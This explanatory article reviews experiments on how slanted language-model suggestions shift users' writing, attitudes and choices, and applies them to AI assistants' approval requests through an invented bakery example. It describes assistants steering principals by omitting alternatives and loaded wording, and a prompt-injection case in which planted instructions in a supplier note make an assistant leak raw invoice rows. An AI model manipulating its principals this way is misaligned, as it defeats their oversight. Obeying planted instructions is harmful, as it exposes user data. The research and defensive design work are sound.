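# Evidence that language-model suggestions shift users' opinions and choices

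## How a model's suggestion can influence someone, and how experiments measure it

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. People use these models to write emails and essays, summarise long documents, choose products and make plans. In each of these uses, the model shows text to someone who is about to say or decide something, and that text may favour one side or option. Sometimes a company or researcher has set the model up to do this, and sometimes the bias results from training without anyone intending it. Since 2023, researchers have run experiments to test whether people who use biased models adopt the opinions and make the choices that the models' text favours.

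*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "latent persuasion" for influence that doesn't require someone to compose a message for an audience, as they would for an advertisement or a campaign speech. A model that produces some views more often than others makes those views easier to express, much as a pre-ticked box makes one choice easier than another, and its users may shift toward them. People can see a pre-ticked box, but even the company that made a model may not notice its leaning. To test this idea, researchers first need to distinguish the different things that "suggestion" and "influence" can each mean, because they may not behave alike.

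### What the model puts in front of the user

The smallest kind of suggestion is a continuation. Someone types half a sentence and pauses, and the model offers the rest in grey text, so the writer sees the model's view in fragments while still forming a thought. In the editor that Jakesch and colleagues built, the grey text appeared about a second and a half after the writer stopped, and the writer could accept it one word at a time with the tab key or keep typing.

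With a full draft, the model writes and the person corrects. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) used a version of this setup. Writers rated how far they agreed with a political proposition, listed their reasons in bullet points and wrote those out as a paragraph. The researchers also asked them to edit a model's paragraph until it reflected their opinion. Any sentence the writer overlooks in a draft stays in the text under the writer's name, whereas a suggested continuation disappears if the writer ignores it.

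A user who reads a summary will probably not read the original. The summary influences the user mostly through what it includes and omits, so a model that reduces forty pages to five sentences can influence the user even if all five are true. To object to an omission, the user has to go back to the original, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

A recommendation endorses a particular option. It is the most open of these forms, since the user knows they are being given advice. A list of options may influence a choice without recommending anything, because it affects which alternatives a person considers. Someone who asks for holiday ideas and gets three beach towns may never think of the mountains. Everyday products combine these forms. For example, a shopping assistant summarises reviews, lists three kettles and recommends one. To find out which form influenced the user, an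 experimenter has to vary one and hold the others constant.

### Expressed opinion, attitude and choice

An expressed opinion is the view stated in a text that the user writes or accepts, so other people can judge it by reading the text. Jakesch and colleagues had participants write about whether social media is good for society, then split each post into sentences and paid raters to label each one as arguing that social media is good, bad, both or neither.

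Here, an attitude is the view a person reports afterwards, when asked without the assistant. Psychologists mean something a little deeper. Eagly and Chaiken's *The Psychology of Attitudes* (1993) defines an attitude as an inner tendency to regard a thing with some degree of favour or disfavour, distinct from the responses that express it. Surveys can't measure this tendency directly, so an answer to a direct question is an imperfect substitute, though a better one than a text that a program half wrote.

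A choice is what the person does: buys, signs, donates, approves. When choices shift toward the option the model favours, that shift is steering.

These three may not change together. For example, a student writing about social media might accept a suggested sentence about cyberbullying because it is true and fits the essay. The student's opinion hasn't changed, but the essay is more critical than it would have been if that sentence had been about keeping up with distant friends. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people writing essays with such an assistant, describes writers who were willing to take in suggestions they agreed with. If agreement is enough for writers to accept a suggestion, the model's topics become the essay's topics. Haste can have the same effect, since accepting a sentence is quicker than writing one.

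A suggestion may also change what someone writes, and the writing may then change their attitude. According to self-perception theory, people without a firm view infer what they think partly from what they have done, so someone who has just written four sentences against social media may conclude that they are against it. Jakesch and colleagues discuss this as one of three possible routes. The model may also supply arguments the writer had not thought of, or the writer may go along with it as they would with a knowledgeable companion.

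People's choices can change even when their opinions don't. A person may think as well as ever of an alternative and still not pick it because it was missing from the list they were shown. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which looked at how software practitioners handle permissions, warns that repeatedly clicking "allow" may reflect fatigue rather than preference. Political scientists draw a related distinction between persuasion, which changes minds, and mobilisation, which gets people who already agree to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) apply that distinction to conversations with AI in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. An attitude can also change without affecting a choice, as when someone comes to dislike their bank but never switches.

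### An assistant that asks its principal

Many AI assistants can now send messages, move files and place orders as well as write, and they need permission for some of these actions. A principal is the person an assistant acts for and whose approval it seeks. Law and economics have long used the term in a similar way, as when a broker's client is called the broker's principal. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, uses the term more broadly for all those whose instructions a model should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. These include Anthropic, the businesses that build products on the model, and the user.

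An approval request, such as "Shall I pay the invoice?", is a question in which the assistant asks its principal to allow, refuse or choose among actions. A question such as "Which address should the invoice go to?" asks for a missing fact instead. Under *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of whether models can tell when to ask before acting, a model should ask for authorisation when the action is clear and feasible but needs the user's explicit permission, and for information when it lacks a fact the task requires.

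The owner of a small bakery might use an AI assistant to manage its suppliers. The assistant reads emails and invoices, tracks deliveries and places routine orders, but needs permission to commit the bakery to a contract. One morning it sends the owner this message: "The contract with your packaging supplier ends on the 30th. They have been reliable, and the new price is only 4% higher. Shall I renew for twelve months, or let the contract lapse?" The owner, who has a queue at the counter, taps "renew".

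Suppose the firm's records also show that three of the year's fifty deliveries came late, that a rival has offered the same boxes for 6% less, and that the old contract can be extended month by month. The message mentions none of this. "They have been reliable" is a defensible summary of fifty deliveries. The message gives two options but leaves out the rival, the monthly extension and negotiating the price. The wording also encourages renewal, because "only" makes the 4% seem small and "lapse" makes the alternative sound like neglect. The message contains no explicit recommendation and no false statement, yet a different message based on the same records might well have led to a different answer. The owner could check the records, but people use an assistant largely to avoid having to do that.

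Software companies deliberately build this sort of exchange. Cloudscape (2025), Amazon's public guidance for interface designers, calls for an explicit decision to approve or reject before a single consequential action. To keep a human in the loop, the AI itself presents the proposed changes and their potential effects before carrying them out. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) describes three settings for each permission in the Claude chatbot: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". People disagree on whether experiments with essays and shopping lists apply to the bakery owner, but the methods for measuring influence are the same, so the bakery example can be used to explain them.

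### How an experiment isolates the influence

Watching what owners do would reveal little about an assistant's influence, because if owners with a slanted assistant renewed more contracts, they might just have had better suppliers. Suppose instead that researchers recruit 200 owners of small firms and ask them all to decide on the same packaging supplier. A coin toss determines whether each owner reads the message above or, in the control group, a neutral message that includes all the alternatives. With this random assignment, the two groups differ only by chance and in the message they read. Researchers can therefore treat a difference between the groups' decisions as the effect of the message plus random noise, as EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* explains.

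Suppose 52 of the 100 owners in the control group renew, and 66 of the 100 who read the slanted message do. The difference is 14 percentage points. It is also a rise of about 27%, since 14 is about 27% of 52, and the two figures are easy to confuse. In groups of this size, chance alone would produce a gap of at least seven points in either direction about one time in three. A gap of 14 points is therefore worth taking seriously, while a gap of five would be very weak evidence of an effect.

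How to interpret the difference depends on what the control group did. Jakesch and colleagues had their control group write without an assistant, so a gap between that group and the others could come from having any assistant as well as from its slant. To isolate the effect of the slant, they used two assistants that leaned in opposite directions and compared those two groups. In the experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, the control group also talked with an AI, but about a neutral, non-political topic, so the comparison excludes the effect of simply chatting with a machine.

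Attitudes usually come as ratings, and these need a different yardstick. Suppose that the owners rate the supplier from 0 to 100, once before they see any message and once after. In the slanted group the average goes from 60 to 66. In the control group it goes from 60 to 62, perhaps because thinking about any decent supplier for ten minutes makes one like it better. The slant accounts for the four points between 66 and 62, and the other two would have come anyway. Whether four points is a lot depends on how widely individual owners differ, so researchers divide by that spread, the standard deviation. If it is 20 points, the effect size is

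d = (66 − 62) / 20 = 0.2.

By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. If the ratings follow a bell curve and we pick one owner at random from each group, the owner who read the slanted message gives the higher rating about 56% of the time when d is 0.2 and about 64% when d is 0.5, compared with 50% when there is no effect.

Asking people's opinions beforehand as well as afterwards removes much of the variation caused by their initial disagreement, so a study needs fewer participants. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, cite an estimate by Clifford, Sheagley and Piston. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2, a study needs about 1,000 people if it asks only afterwards, and between 200 and 600 if it asks both times. Researchers have worried that the first question makes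 people think about the topic, commits them to their first answer or reveals the study's purpose. In a test with 13,163 respondents, Jordan and colleagues found that asking twice makes effects look smaller, but only slightly. Jakesch and colleagues did not ask first because they feared committing people to an answer. They asked at the end what participants had believed before the task, which is a weaker measure because the assistant may also have influenced what participants remembered.

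A demand effect is a change in answers because participants guess what the experimenter hopes to find. An owner in the bakery study might notice that the message pushes renewal unusually hard, guess the study's purpose and tap "renew" to be helpful. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) conclude in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* that good design is normally enough to deal with this. Such design can be simple. Jakesch and colleagues, for example, kept the main attitude question away from the end of the writing task and asked participants what they thought the study was about.

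*Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018) tested this pressure more directly by deliberately changing what participants believed the researchers wanted. The resulting shifts were used to estimate limits on how much such beliefs could matter, which averaged 0.13 standard deviations over 11 classic tasks. Participants' unprompted guesses in an ordinary study should usually have a smaller effect. Still, 0.13 is fairly close to 0.2, the usual benchmark for a small effect, so small effects need better protection against this objection than medium ones.

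Nobody in the bakery study has to live with the boxes. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects*, calls stakes real when choices in an experiment have consequences outside it, and hypothetical when they have none. Fitzgerald cites analyses, each pooling many earlier studies, which estimate that people overstate what they would pay by 35% to 200% when no money changes hands. Researchers can make stakes real by paying participants according to what they choose, or by carrying out a few of their choices, picked at random. Hackenburg and colleagues invited people to sign an actual petition with their name and email address.

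Hypothetical choices can mislead a study of influence if the model's effect differs when the stakes are real, whether or not they also inflate the average. Suppose the researchers repeat the bakery study with real money, and now 57% of owners in the control group and 61% in the slanted group renew. Averaged over both groups, 59% renew, exactly as in the hypothetical version, so anyone who compared only the averages would conclude that stakes make no difference. But the message's effect has fallen from 14 points to 4. The difference between the two effects is (66 − 52) − (61 − 57) = 10 points, and only an experiment that varies both the message and the stakes can measure it. Real stakes could change the effect in either direction, because owners with money at risk might read more carefully or rely more on the assistant.

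## Three views on whether the findings apply to approval requests

Unlike a volunteer writing an essay, the bakery owner who taps "renew" has money at risk, knows the business, relies on the assistant every day and answers in a second or two. Research on influence supports three views of how the assistant's request affects that answer. The first is that a model's text influences people generally and mostly without their noticing, so a yes to a question the assistant wrote is weak evidence of what the principal wants. Sceptics hold the second view, that the effects come from deliberately slanted models, casual tasks and paid participants, and shrink in ordinary use. Researchers who design approval screens hold the third, that influence depends on the form of the request and on what the approver can check. These researchers write about approval directly, while the first two views, as set out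 here, are inferences from work on essays and political conversations.

### Influence is general and mostly unnoticed

According to Jakesch and colleagues, latent persuasion can happen without anyone wanting a particular outcome. A language model may be "opinionated by accident", and its leaning may vary with the user, the product and the context. If so, the assistant's message to the bakery owner might not be neutral even if nobody set out to influence the owner.

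The argument that this influence is general rests on how it seems to work. Jakesch and colleagues found that participants' essays leaned toward the assistant's side from the first sentence. If good arguments had persuaded the participants, the shift should have been gradual. Participants' comments also didn't suggest that they felt obliged to go along with the assistant. The researchers therefore suspected that much of the influence came from suggestions interrupting writers' own thinking, so that they spent the time judging the suggestions instead.

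*Reactive Writers*, by some of the same researchers, develops this idea. A person writing alone searches their memory for something to say. With an assistant, they tend to read a suggestion and ask whether they agree with it, often before they have finished working out their own idea. They still feel in full control because they can always edit the text. *Reactive Writers* compares such assistants to agenda-setting technologies, which influence what topics people think about, and argues that even a model without an obvious political leaning would have this problem, since any assistant has to choose which examples and arguments to offer.

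An approval request goes further than a writing suggestion because the bakery owner starts from the assistant's question, without even the half sentence of their own that the essay writer begins with. The owner considers "Renew, or let it lapse?" but never asks "What should I do about boxes?" Being able to refuse may give the owner the same feeling of control that the writers had. *Reactive Writers* does not discuss approval, but its account of writing fits the owner's situation closely.

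People may also mistake influence for help. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), which extends the question of influence to delegated tasks, cites user research in which people took some manipulative chatbot behaviour for ordinary assistance. Rejecting the assistant's words may not prevent influence either. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) reports that most participants were unaware of the bias and that warnings did not reduce its effect. Deliberate bias is also a concern. Mor Naaman, who worked on both the 2023 and 2026 experiments, calls bias explicitly built into AI "a very plausible scenario" in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

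Approval is weaker evidence of what people want when a smaller share of those who approve would still do so after reading all the records. In the invented bakery experiment, 52 of 100 owners renewed after a neutral message and 66 of 100 after a slanted one. Suppose that 50 owners in each group would want to renew if they had read all the records. After the neutral message, 45 of those 50 renew, as do 7 of the other 50, so 87% of renewals (45 of 52) come from owners who would want the contract. After the slanted message, 48 of the 50 renew, as do 18 of the others, and the share falls to 73% (48 of 66). Refusals become slightly better evidence, because 94% of the owners who refuse after the slanted message (32 of 34) would not want the contract, compared with 90% (43 of 48) after the neutral one.

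A slant does more harm at scale because it pushes every answer the same way. Careless mistakes partly cancel out over many decisions, because owners sometimes approve what they don't want and sometimes refuse what they do. Jakesch and colleagues point out that millions of people will use the same model, and a busy assistant might put hundreds of questions to one owner in a year.

The findings apply less clearly to approval requests because the owner writes nothing. Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that their assistant influenced people more than the same suggestions shown as static text, and they attribute part of the difference to people working the biased views into their own writing. An owner who reads three sentences and taps a button is closer to someone reading the static text. However, Williams-Ceci told Dolan (2026), for *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think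 about important topics*, that the experiments were not designed to identify the mechanism. If writing accounts for most of the influence, approval requests should influence people less than writing assistants do.

### The effects shrink in ordinary use

Sceptics can point out that Jakesch and colleagues needed two instructions to keep their assistant slanted. The first, hidden before each participant's text, specified which side the model should argue. When a participant argued firmly for the other side, the model followed the participant, so the researchers inserted a second instruction just before the participant's latest sentence. An ordinary assistant has no such instructions, so it may agree with its user. The participants also earned only $1.50 for about six minutes' work, on a topic chosen partly because few people have entrenched views about it. Jakesch and colleagues acknowledge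 that most models in real products will have less definite opinions. They add that people will use those models repeatedly, which a single session can't capture.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) found that covert arguments in everyday chatbot conversations barely moved people's opinions, even with repeated use. A single openly persuasive conversation had a much larger effect, but the researchers reason that chatbots cannot force anyone to have one, so experiments that assign people to such conversations probably overstate the danger to democracies. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly found that models told to argue for a side were persuasive, while ordinary informational conversations had no detectable effect.

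Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, calls what the experiments measure "easy-mode persuasion" because participants have agreed to pay attention, probably don't hold their views strongly, and trust the model by default. Outside the laboratory, people can ignore the message. In the 2026 US midterm elections, one campaign that used chatbots to text voters reported that only 1.7% of those it targeted replied. Tadepalli also notes that Republicans paid for about 90% of AI-generated campaign advertising and then did worse than the polls predicted. This is weaker evidence, since many factors affect an election result and the advertising might have limited the losses.

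Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, likewise considers being persuasive the easy part, getting someone's attention harder, and changing a view they already hold harder still. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, reaches a similar conclusion less confidently, and warns that nobody understands AI's persuasive abilities very well.

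None of these sceptics was writing about approval requests, but their reasoning suggests a reassuring view of the bakery example. Nobody has told the assistant to favour the current supplier. The owner knows the business, loses money from mistakes and can replace an assistant that gives bad advice. Suppose the assistant's wording adds just one unwanted renewal to the 52 that follow a neutral message. Then 45 of the 53 approvals, or 85%, come from owners who want the contract, only slightly less than the 87% with the neutral message.

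But the obstacles that sceptics emphasise are often missing when an assistant asks for approval. A voter can ignore a campaign's text message, but an assistant that needs permission can't continue until its principal answers. The principal has also already chosen to rely on the assistant. A bakery owner with firm views on immigration may have none on cardboard boxes. In these respects the owner resembles a participant in an experiment more than a voter at home. Tadepalli also limits the argument to models that communicate information and opinions directly, and sets aside cases such as an AI that controls what a platform recommends. An assistant that decides which options its principal sees has a similar kind of control.

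The sceptics' better reply is that approval requests are short. Much of the persuasive effect of conversations seems to come from facts. In *Just the Facts* (2026), for example, a model was far less effective at reducing belief in conspiracy theories when researchers told it to argue without evidence. An approval request has room for very few facts, which limits how well an assistant can argue for renewal, but the assistant can still leave out the rival supplier.

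### Influence depends on the request and on what the approver can check

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) starts from a mistake that has little to do with persuasion. A user asks an assistant to reconcile some supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. One supplier's note contains planted instructions that cause the assistant to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The assistant then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient, the assistant is allowed to send files, and the file name is unremarkable. Even a careful reading of the request would not show the user that sending the file would break their own rule.

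Showing the user everything the assistant did would supply the missing fact, but the user would still have to work out which of a dozen steps mattered. Hossain and colleagues therefore propose four principles for an approval screen:

- It repeats the user's original restriction word for word.
- It shows the exact action, file and recipient, taken from a record of events and not from the assistant's description.
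- It states the combined effect of the action and the earlier steps in one place. In the example, the screen explains that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor.
- It links each claim to the events that support it and shows where evidence is missing.

The screen shows the same facts as a complete log, arranged so that the user can judge whether the action breaks the rule. It doesn't include a verdict. In a small study, people using the screen approved fewer unsafe actions than people using a log, but the difference was too uncertain to show that the arrangement helped.

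On this view, an assistant's influence over approvals depends on the request, so it makes little sense to ask how much influence assistants have in general. They have a lot of room for influence when the principal must take their word, and less when the principal can easily check the facts. Simon similarly distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. For the bakery, a better request would replace "They have been reliable" with "Three of 50 deliveries came late" and a link to the delivery records. In the invented experiment, 18 owners in the slanted group approved a contract they would have turned down after reading everything, and a request like this should reduce that number.

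Hossain and colleagues addressed planted instructions rather than an assistant that favours one option, so this application is also partly an inference. A record that doesn't depend on the assistant's account should help against both. Their design fits the bakery less well in two other ways. The auditor's client had set a rule in advance, whereas the bakery owner has never said anything about suppliers, so the screen has no restriction to show. More seriously, the record traces where the proposed action came from, and the rival's cheaper boxes played no part in preparing the renewal, so a screen could describe the renewal perfectly without mentioning them. The principles therefore work better against false or vague claims about an action than against the omission of alternatives to it.

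### The questions that divide the views

**Do attitudes change, or only text?** If a slanted assistant changes only what principals write or accept, they keep their own views and may return to them on a second reading. If it changes their attitudes, asking them a week later whether they wanted a contract they approved won't reveal the problem, because they will sincerely say yes.

The sceptics' case depends heavily on slant rarely arising unless someone intends it. Two papers provide evidence against them from models that nobody had told to take a side. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) describes a model whose versions of people's posts about feminism were systematically more favourable to it than the originals. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) reports that training can make models more inclined to persuade unprompted, even when the training examples cover only harmless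 topics. Neither finding shows that an assistant would lean toward renewing contracts, and it might lean toward whichever answer lets it finish the task.

**Do suggestions change choices with real consequences?** An approval is an action, but most of the evidence behind the first two views concerns opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if effects on attitudes and behaviour are only weakly correlated, studies that measure only attitudes reveal little about what changes behaviour.

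**Do people consider fewer options?** Sceptics can argue that an experienced owner will think of alternatives the assistant leaves out. If owners don't, making every claim on the screen easy to check will not solve the problem, and someone other than the assistant may have to supply the alternatives.

**Does the influence last, and can people resist it?** Influence can affect a single approval if it lasts until the owner taps the button. Duration matters more when the same assistant asks many related questions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that part of the effect of a political conversation remained a month later. The evidence on whether people can resist is mixed. Warnings did not protect participants in the experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, while *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*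 (2026) reports, as its title indicates, some protection. If warnings work, a label on each request might be enough. Otherwise, principals will need a way of checking requests that works even when they aren't alert to influence.

**Do approvers behave like the participants in these experiments?** Approvers have more to lose than someone writing a practice essay, and they usually know more about the subject. But after answering many requests from an assistant that has been right each time, they may check the next one less carefully.

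## Do slanted writing assistants change what people think, or only what they write?

Slanted writing assistants change what people think as well as what they write, but they change the writing more. In the 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, the first to test such an assistant on a public issue, the effect size was about 0.5 for what people wrote and about 0.2 for the attitudes they reported afterwards. Williams-Ceci and colleagues also found attitude shifts in their 2026 experiments on five other topics. How this applies to the bakery owner who taps "renew" depends on why the attitudes changed, because some of the likely causes require a person to write and others only require reading.

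### The 2023 experiment on social media

Earlier studies had suggested that a slanted assistant could affect people's reviews of restaurants and films. Jakesch and colleagues tested whether one could also affect people's views on a political question. They recruited 1,506 adults in the United States and had each of them write at least five sentences in reply to a post, on a mock Reddit page, about whether social media is good for society. The control group of 507 people wrote without an assistant, 508 had an assistant slanted in favour of social media, and 491 had one slanted against it.

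Both assistants used OpenAI's GPT-3 model and differed only in their hidden instructions. The researchers chose a strong slant to find out how much influence was possible, but the model didn't always follow its instructions. Raters judged that 86% of the complete sentences it suggested supported the intended side, compared with only 62% of its suggestions for finishing a sentence the participant had started.

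People who wrote alone were mildly critical of social media, arguing that it is bad in 38% of their sentences and good in 28%. Participants with the favourable assistant were 2.04 times more likely than this group to argue that social media is good, and those with the critical assistant were 2.0 times more likely to argue that it is bad. These figures almost certainly describe odds rather than percentages, because odds are what the researchers' statistical method normally produces. The average scores also support this reading. If the percentage of critical sentences had doubled to 76%, the essays would have averaged −0.52 or lower on a scale where a critical sentence counts as −1 and a favourable one as 1, but the reported shift implies about −0.39. Doubling the odds raises critical sentences from 38% to about 55% and favourable ones from 28% to about 44%, which are still large increases.

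Most of the paid participants did not simply press the tab key to finish sooner. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without help, wrote about 25% with the model and accepted only 11.5% whole. About one in four accepted no suggestions, while one in ten took more than three-quarters of their post from the model.

Haste played a part. Among participants who finished in under 160 seconds, the average essay moved 0.38 points toward the assistant's side on a scale from −1 to 1. Among those who took four to six minutes, it moved 0.20 points (d = 0.34). Four minutes is enough time to write five sentences, so convenience can't explain the whole effect. But participants set their own pace, and those who took longer may have known or cared more about the topic, so the comparison doesn't show that slowing people down would halve the influence.

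After the writing task, participants answered a survey without the assistant. In the control group, 35% said social media is good for society, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant (d = 0.22). The critical assistant moved answers the other way (d = 0.19). Adding the two effects gives a difference of about 0.4 between the groups that had an assistant, which is the best measure of the slant's effect.

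Participants did not state their opinions before writing, so these results rely on random assignment having made the groups alike at the start. When participants later recalled their earlier views, their recollections also leaned toward the assistant's side, by 0.14 standard deviations. The assistant may have altered those memories, or the groups may have differed slightly from the start, in which case the true effect on attitudes would be smaller than 0.2. Ruling out an initial difference would require recording opinions before the writing task.

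Few participants noticed the slant. When the assistant agreed with them, only 10% said its suggestions were unbalanced. When it disagreed, 30% did, but more than half still called the suggestions balanced and reasonable. The people whose view the assistant shared accepted the most help, but only about a third of them thought it had inspired or changed their argument, compared with a fifth of the others.

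*Interacting with next-phrase suggestions* (2022), a smaller study of people writing film reviews, suggests why slant is hard to notice. One participant, asked about a run of negative suggestions, hadn't thought the system was biased and had assumed it knew the film was bad. An assistant slanted against a film looks accurate to someone who already dislikes it. The bakery owner who likes the current supplier would likewise have trouble noticing the slant in "They have been reliable".

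The low awareness also makes a demand effect less likely, since people can't easily follow a slant to please the researchers if they haven't noticed it. Only about 14% of participants guessed that the study might concern the assistant's effect on opinions.

Suggestions may have less effect on text when they run against what people habitually write. In *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), participants wrote stories with word suggestions from a model set up to follow gender stereotypes or reverse them, for example by always suggesting that a doctor is a woman. According to *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), which reviews this line of research, stereotypes persisted in the stories even when the suggestions went against them. Opinions about social media, which are less entrenched, were probably easier to influence.

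### The 2026 experiments on five other topics

Williams-Ceci and colleagues repeated the basic design with newer models and added the comparisons that the 2023 experiment lacked. In their first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on whether schools should use standardised tests. One group wrote alone. Another had an assistant, based on GPT-3.5, that suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing. A third group read the AI's arguments as a fixed list and then wrote without an assistant. The final survey mixed the question about testing with unrelated ones to disguise the study's purpose.

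People who used the slanted assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than the group that wrote alone, Dolan reports. On the five-point scale, 1 meant no, 3 meant "not sure" and 5 meant yes, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The average would shift by that much if almost half the participants moved one step. If individual answers had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, which would be ordinary on such a scale, the effect size (Cohen's d) would be about 0.4, roughly twice that of either assistant in 2023.

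The second experiment, with 1,097 people, recorded participants' opinions weeks before the writing task. They wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now based on GPT-4, leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. If someone typed "In my view", it might suggest that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishment. Participants moved from their earlier opinions toward the assistant's position, while the control group didn't.

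This largely settles the doubt about the 2023 groups, because each person's later answer can be compared with their earlier one. A difference between the groups at the start therefore can't produce the result. The gap of several weeks also makes it harder for participants to connect the survey with the essay and guess what the researchers wanted. Awareness was again low, and roughly three-quarters of those with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

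Attitudes also shifted among people who accepted none of the assistant's words, who made up about 30% of its users in the first experiment. Williams-Ceci concludes that just seeing the suggestions may be enough to shift attitudes. That would matter a great deal for approval requests, but the inference has two problems.

Random assignment determined who had an assistant, but participants chose whether to accept its suggestions. In the 2023 study, people who disagreed with the model accepted fewer suggestions. If the same was true here, the people who accepted nothing were already unusually hostile to testing, and comparing them with the control group would understate the effect of exposure. If they were confident supporters of testing who preferred their own words, the comparison would overstate the effect. Measuring opinions in advance reduces this bias but doesn't remove it, because people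 who ignore suggestions may also differ in how readily they change their minds.

The other problem is that these people still wrote essays, so someone could reject a suggested sentence about fair university admissions and then make the same point in their own words. A cleaner test would show everyone the suggestions, disable the accept key for a random half, and have another random group read the suggestions without writing anything.

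The list of arguments comes closer to such a test because participants were randomly assigned to read it. It influenced people less than the assistant did, which the researchers attribute partly to the writing itself. But participants saw the list only once, before they had started to think about their essay, whereas the assistant kept making suggestions that responded to what they had just typed. Any of these differences could also have made the assistant more effective. The people who read the list then wrote an essay too, so they weren't purely readers.

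In the second experiment, warnings about the bias failed whether participants saw them before writing or right after. Scientific American quotes Naaman, one of the researchers, as saying "nothing helped". Williams-Ceci was surprised, because similar warnings have had some success against misinformation. She now wonders whether people need to see the warning at the same time as the biased suggestion.

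The failure of the warnings is better evidence against a strong protective effect than against a weak one. If the 1,097 participants were split evenly among four groups (a control group, one with no warning and two that were told about the bias), each group had about 274 people. With groups of that size, the study would probably detect the effect of a warning that removed most of the shift, but it could easily miss the effect of one that removed a quarter of it.

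All these assistants had instructions to take a side. Models without such instructions can also write drafts that misrepresent their users, which is the subject of *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*.

### How writers take up suggestions

*Reactive Writers* reports interviews with 19 people who had just written about social media with one of the two slanted assistants. The interviews explored what happens between a suggestion appearing and a person's attitude changing, which comparing group averages doesn't reveal. The interviewer played back a recording of each session, paused it when a suggestion appeared, and asked what the person had been thinking. The researchers also re-analysed the logs of 1,291 participants from the 2023 experiment, which adds detail about those people but doesn't independently confirm the original result.

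Once writers agreed with a suggestion, they often adapted it by shortening it, changing a few words or adding an example from their own lives. One participant accepted a sentence about social media connecting people all over the world, then felt a need to explain why, using a personal experience. The participant's own explanation therefore supported a claim that the model had introduced.

Participants found it easy to agree with the suggestions. One who had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media accepted suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because they "weren't wrong". Another came to trust the assistant within a single short essay, reading each suggestion in full at first but pressing the tab key without reading to the end after about four sentences.

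Rejected suggestions could also matter. Two people who disagreed with their assistant wrote rebuttals to its suggestions, so the suggestions still determined what they wrote about. Writing a rebuttal might strengthen the writer's original opinion, which would reduce the average shift toward the assistant's view.

In the re-analysis, the researchers used a language model to sort suggestions and essays into 20 topics. Addiction and distraction accounted for 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the text in its users' essays. Participants had written about half of that text themselves. Across all topics, seeing at least one suggestion on a topic roughly quadrupled the odds that a participant wrote about it, and raised the odds that they wrote about it in their own words by 65%.

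Some of this correlation must come from writers influencing the suggestions. The assistant continues whatever the writer has typed, so someone who begins a sentence about addiction will get suggestions about addiction. The researchers describe their work as "not strictly causal". The differences between the groups are firmer evidence, because the researchers assigned the assistants at random. Compared with people writing alone, users of the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, and users of the favourable one wrote more about global connections, friends and family.

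Judging by the logs, participants also appear to have spent time evaluating the suggestions. They got about 31% of their text from the assistant but finished only about 7.5% sooner than people writing alone. Suggestions were on their screens for about 110 seconds of a roughly 250-second session. Suggestions would have been visible for only 72 seconds if the same software had shown them whenever people in the control group paused. The researchers estimate that participants spent at least the difference, about 40 seconds, evaluating the model's ideas. Participants probably spent some of their other pauses doing the same.

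### Why attitudes change

The simplest explanation is that participants learned something from the suggestions. A person who had never connected the death penalty with the Eighth Amendment might reasonably change their mind after reading about the link in a suggestion. Jakesch and colleagues doubt that this explains much, since the essays leaned toward the assistant's side from the first sentence. But participants could have accepted a slanted opening sentence without being convinced by it, so the early slant is weak evidence of when their attitudes changed.

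The fixed list is better evidence, because if information were all that mattered, reading the arguments beforehand should have worked about as well as seeing them in the editor. An earlier version of the 2026 paper, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, concludes only that the added information does not "fully" explain the influence, so it may still explain part of it.

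Self-perception, in which people infer their view from what they have just written, can explain the shift only if they regard the essay as their own. The interviews suggest that they do, because participants felt in control throughout, even when they could see that they had moved away from their original position.

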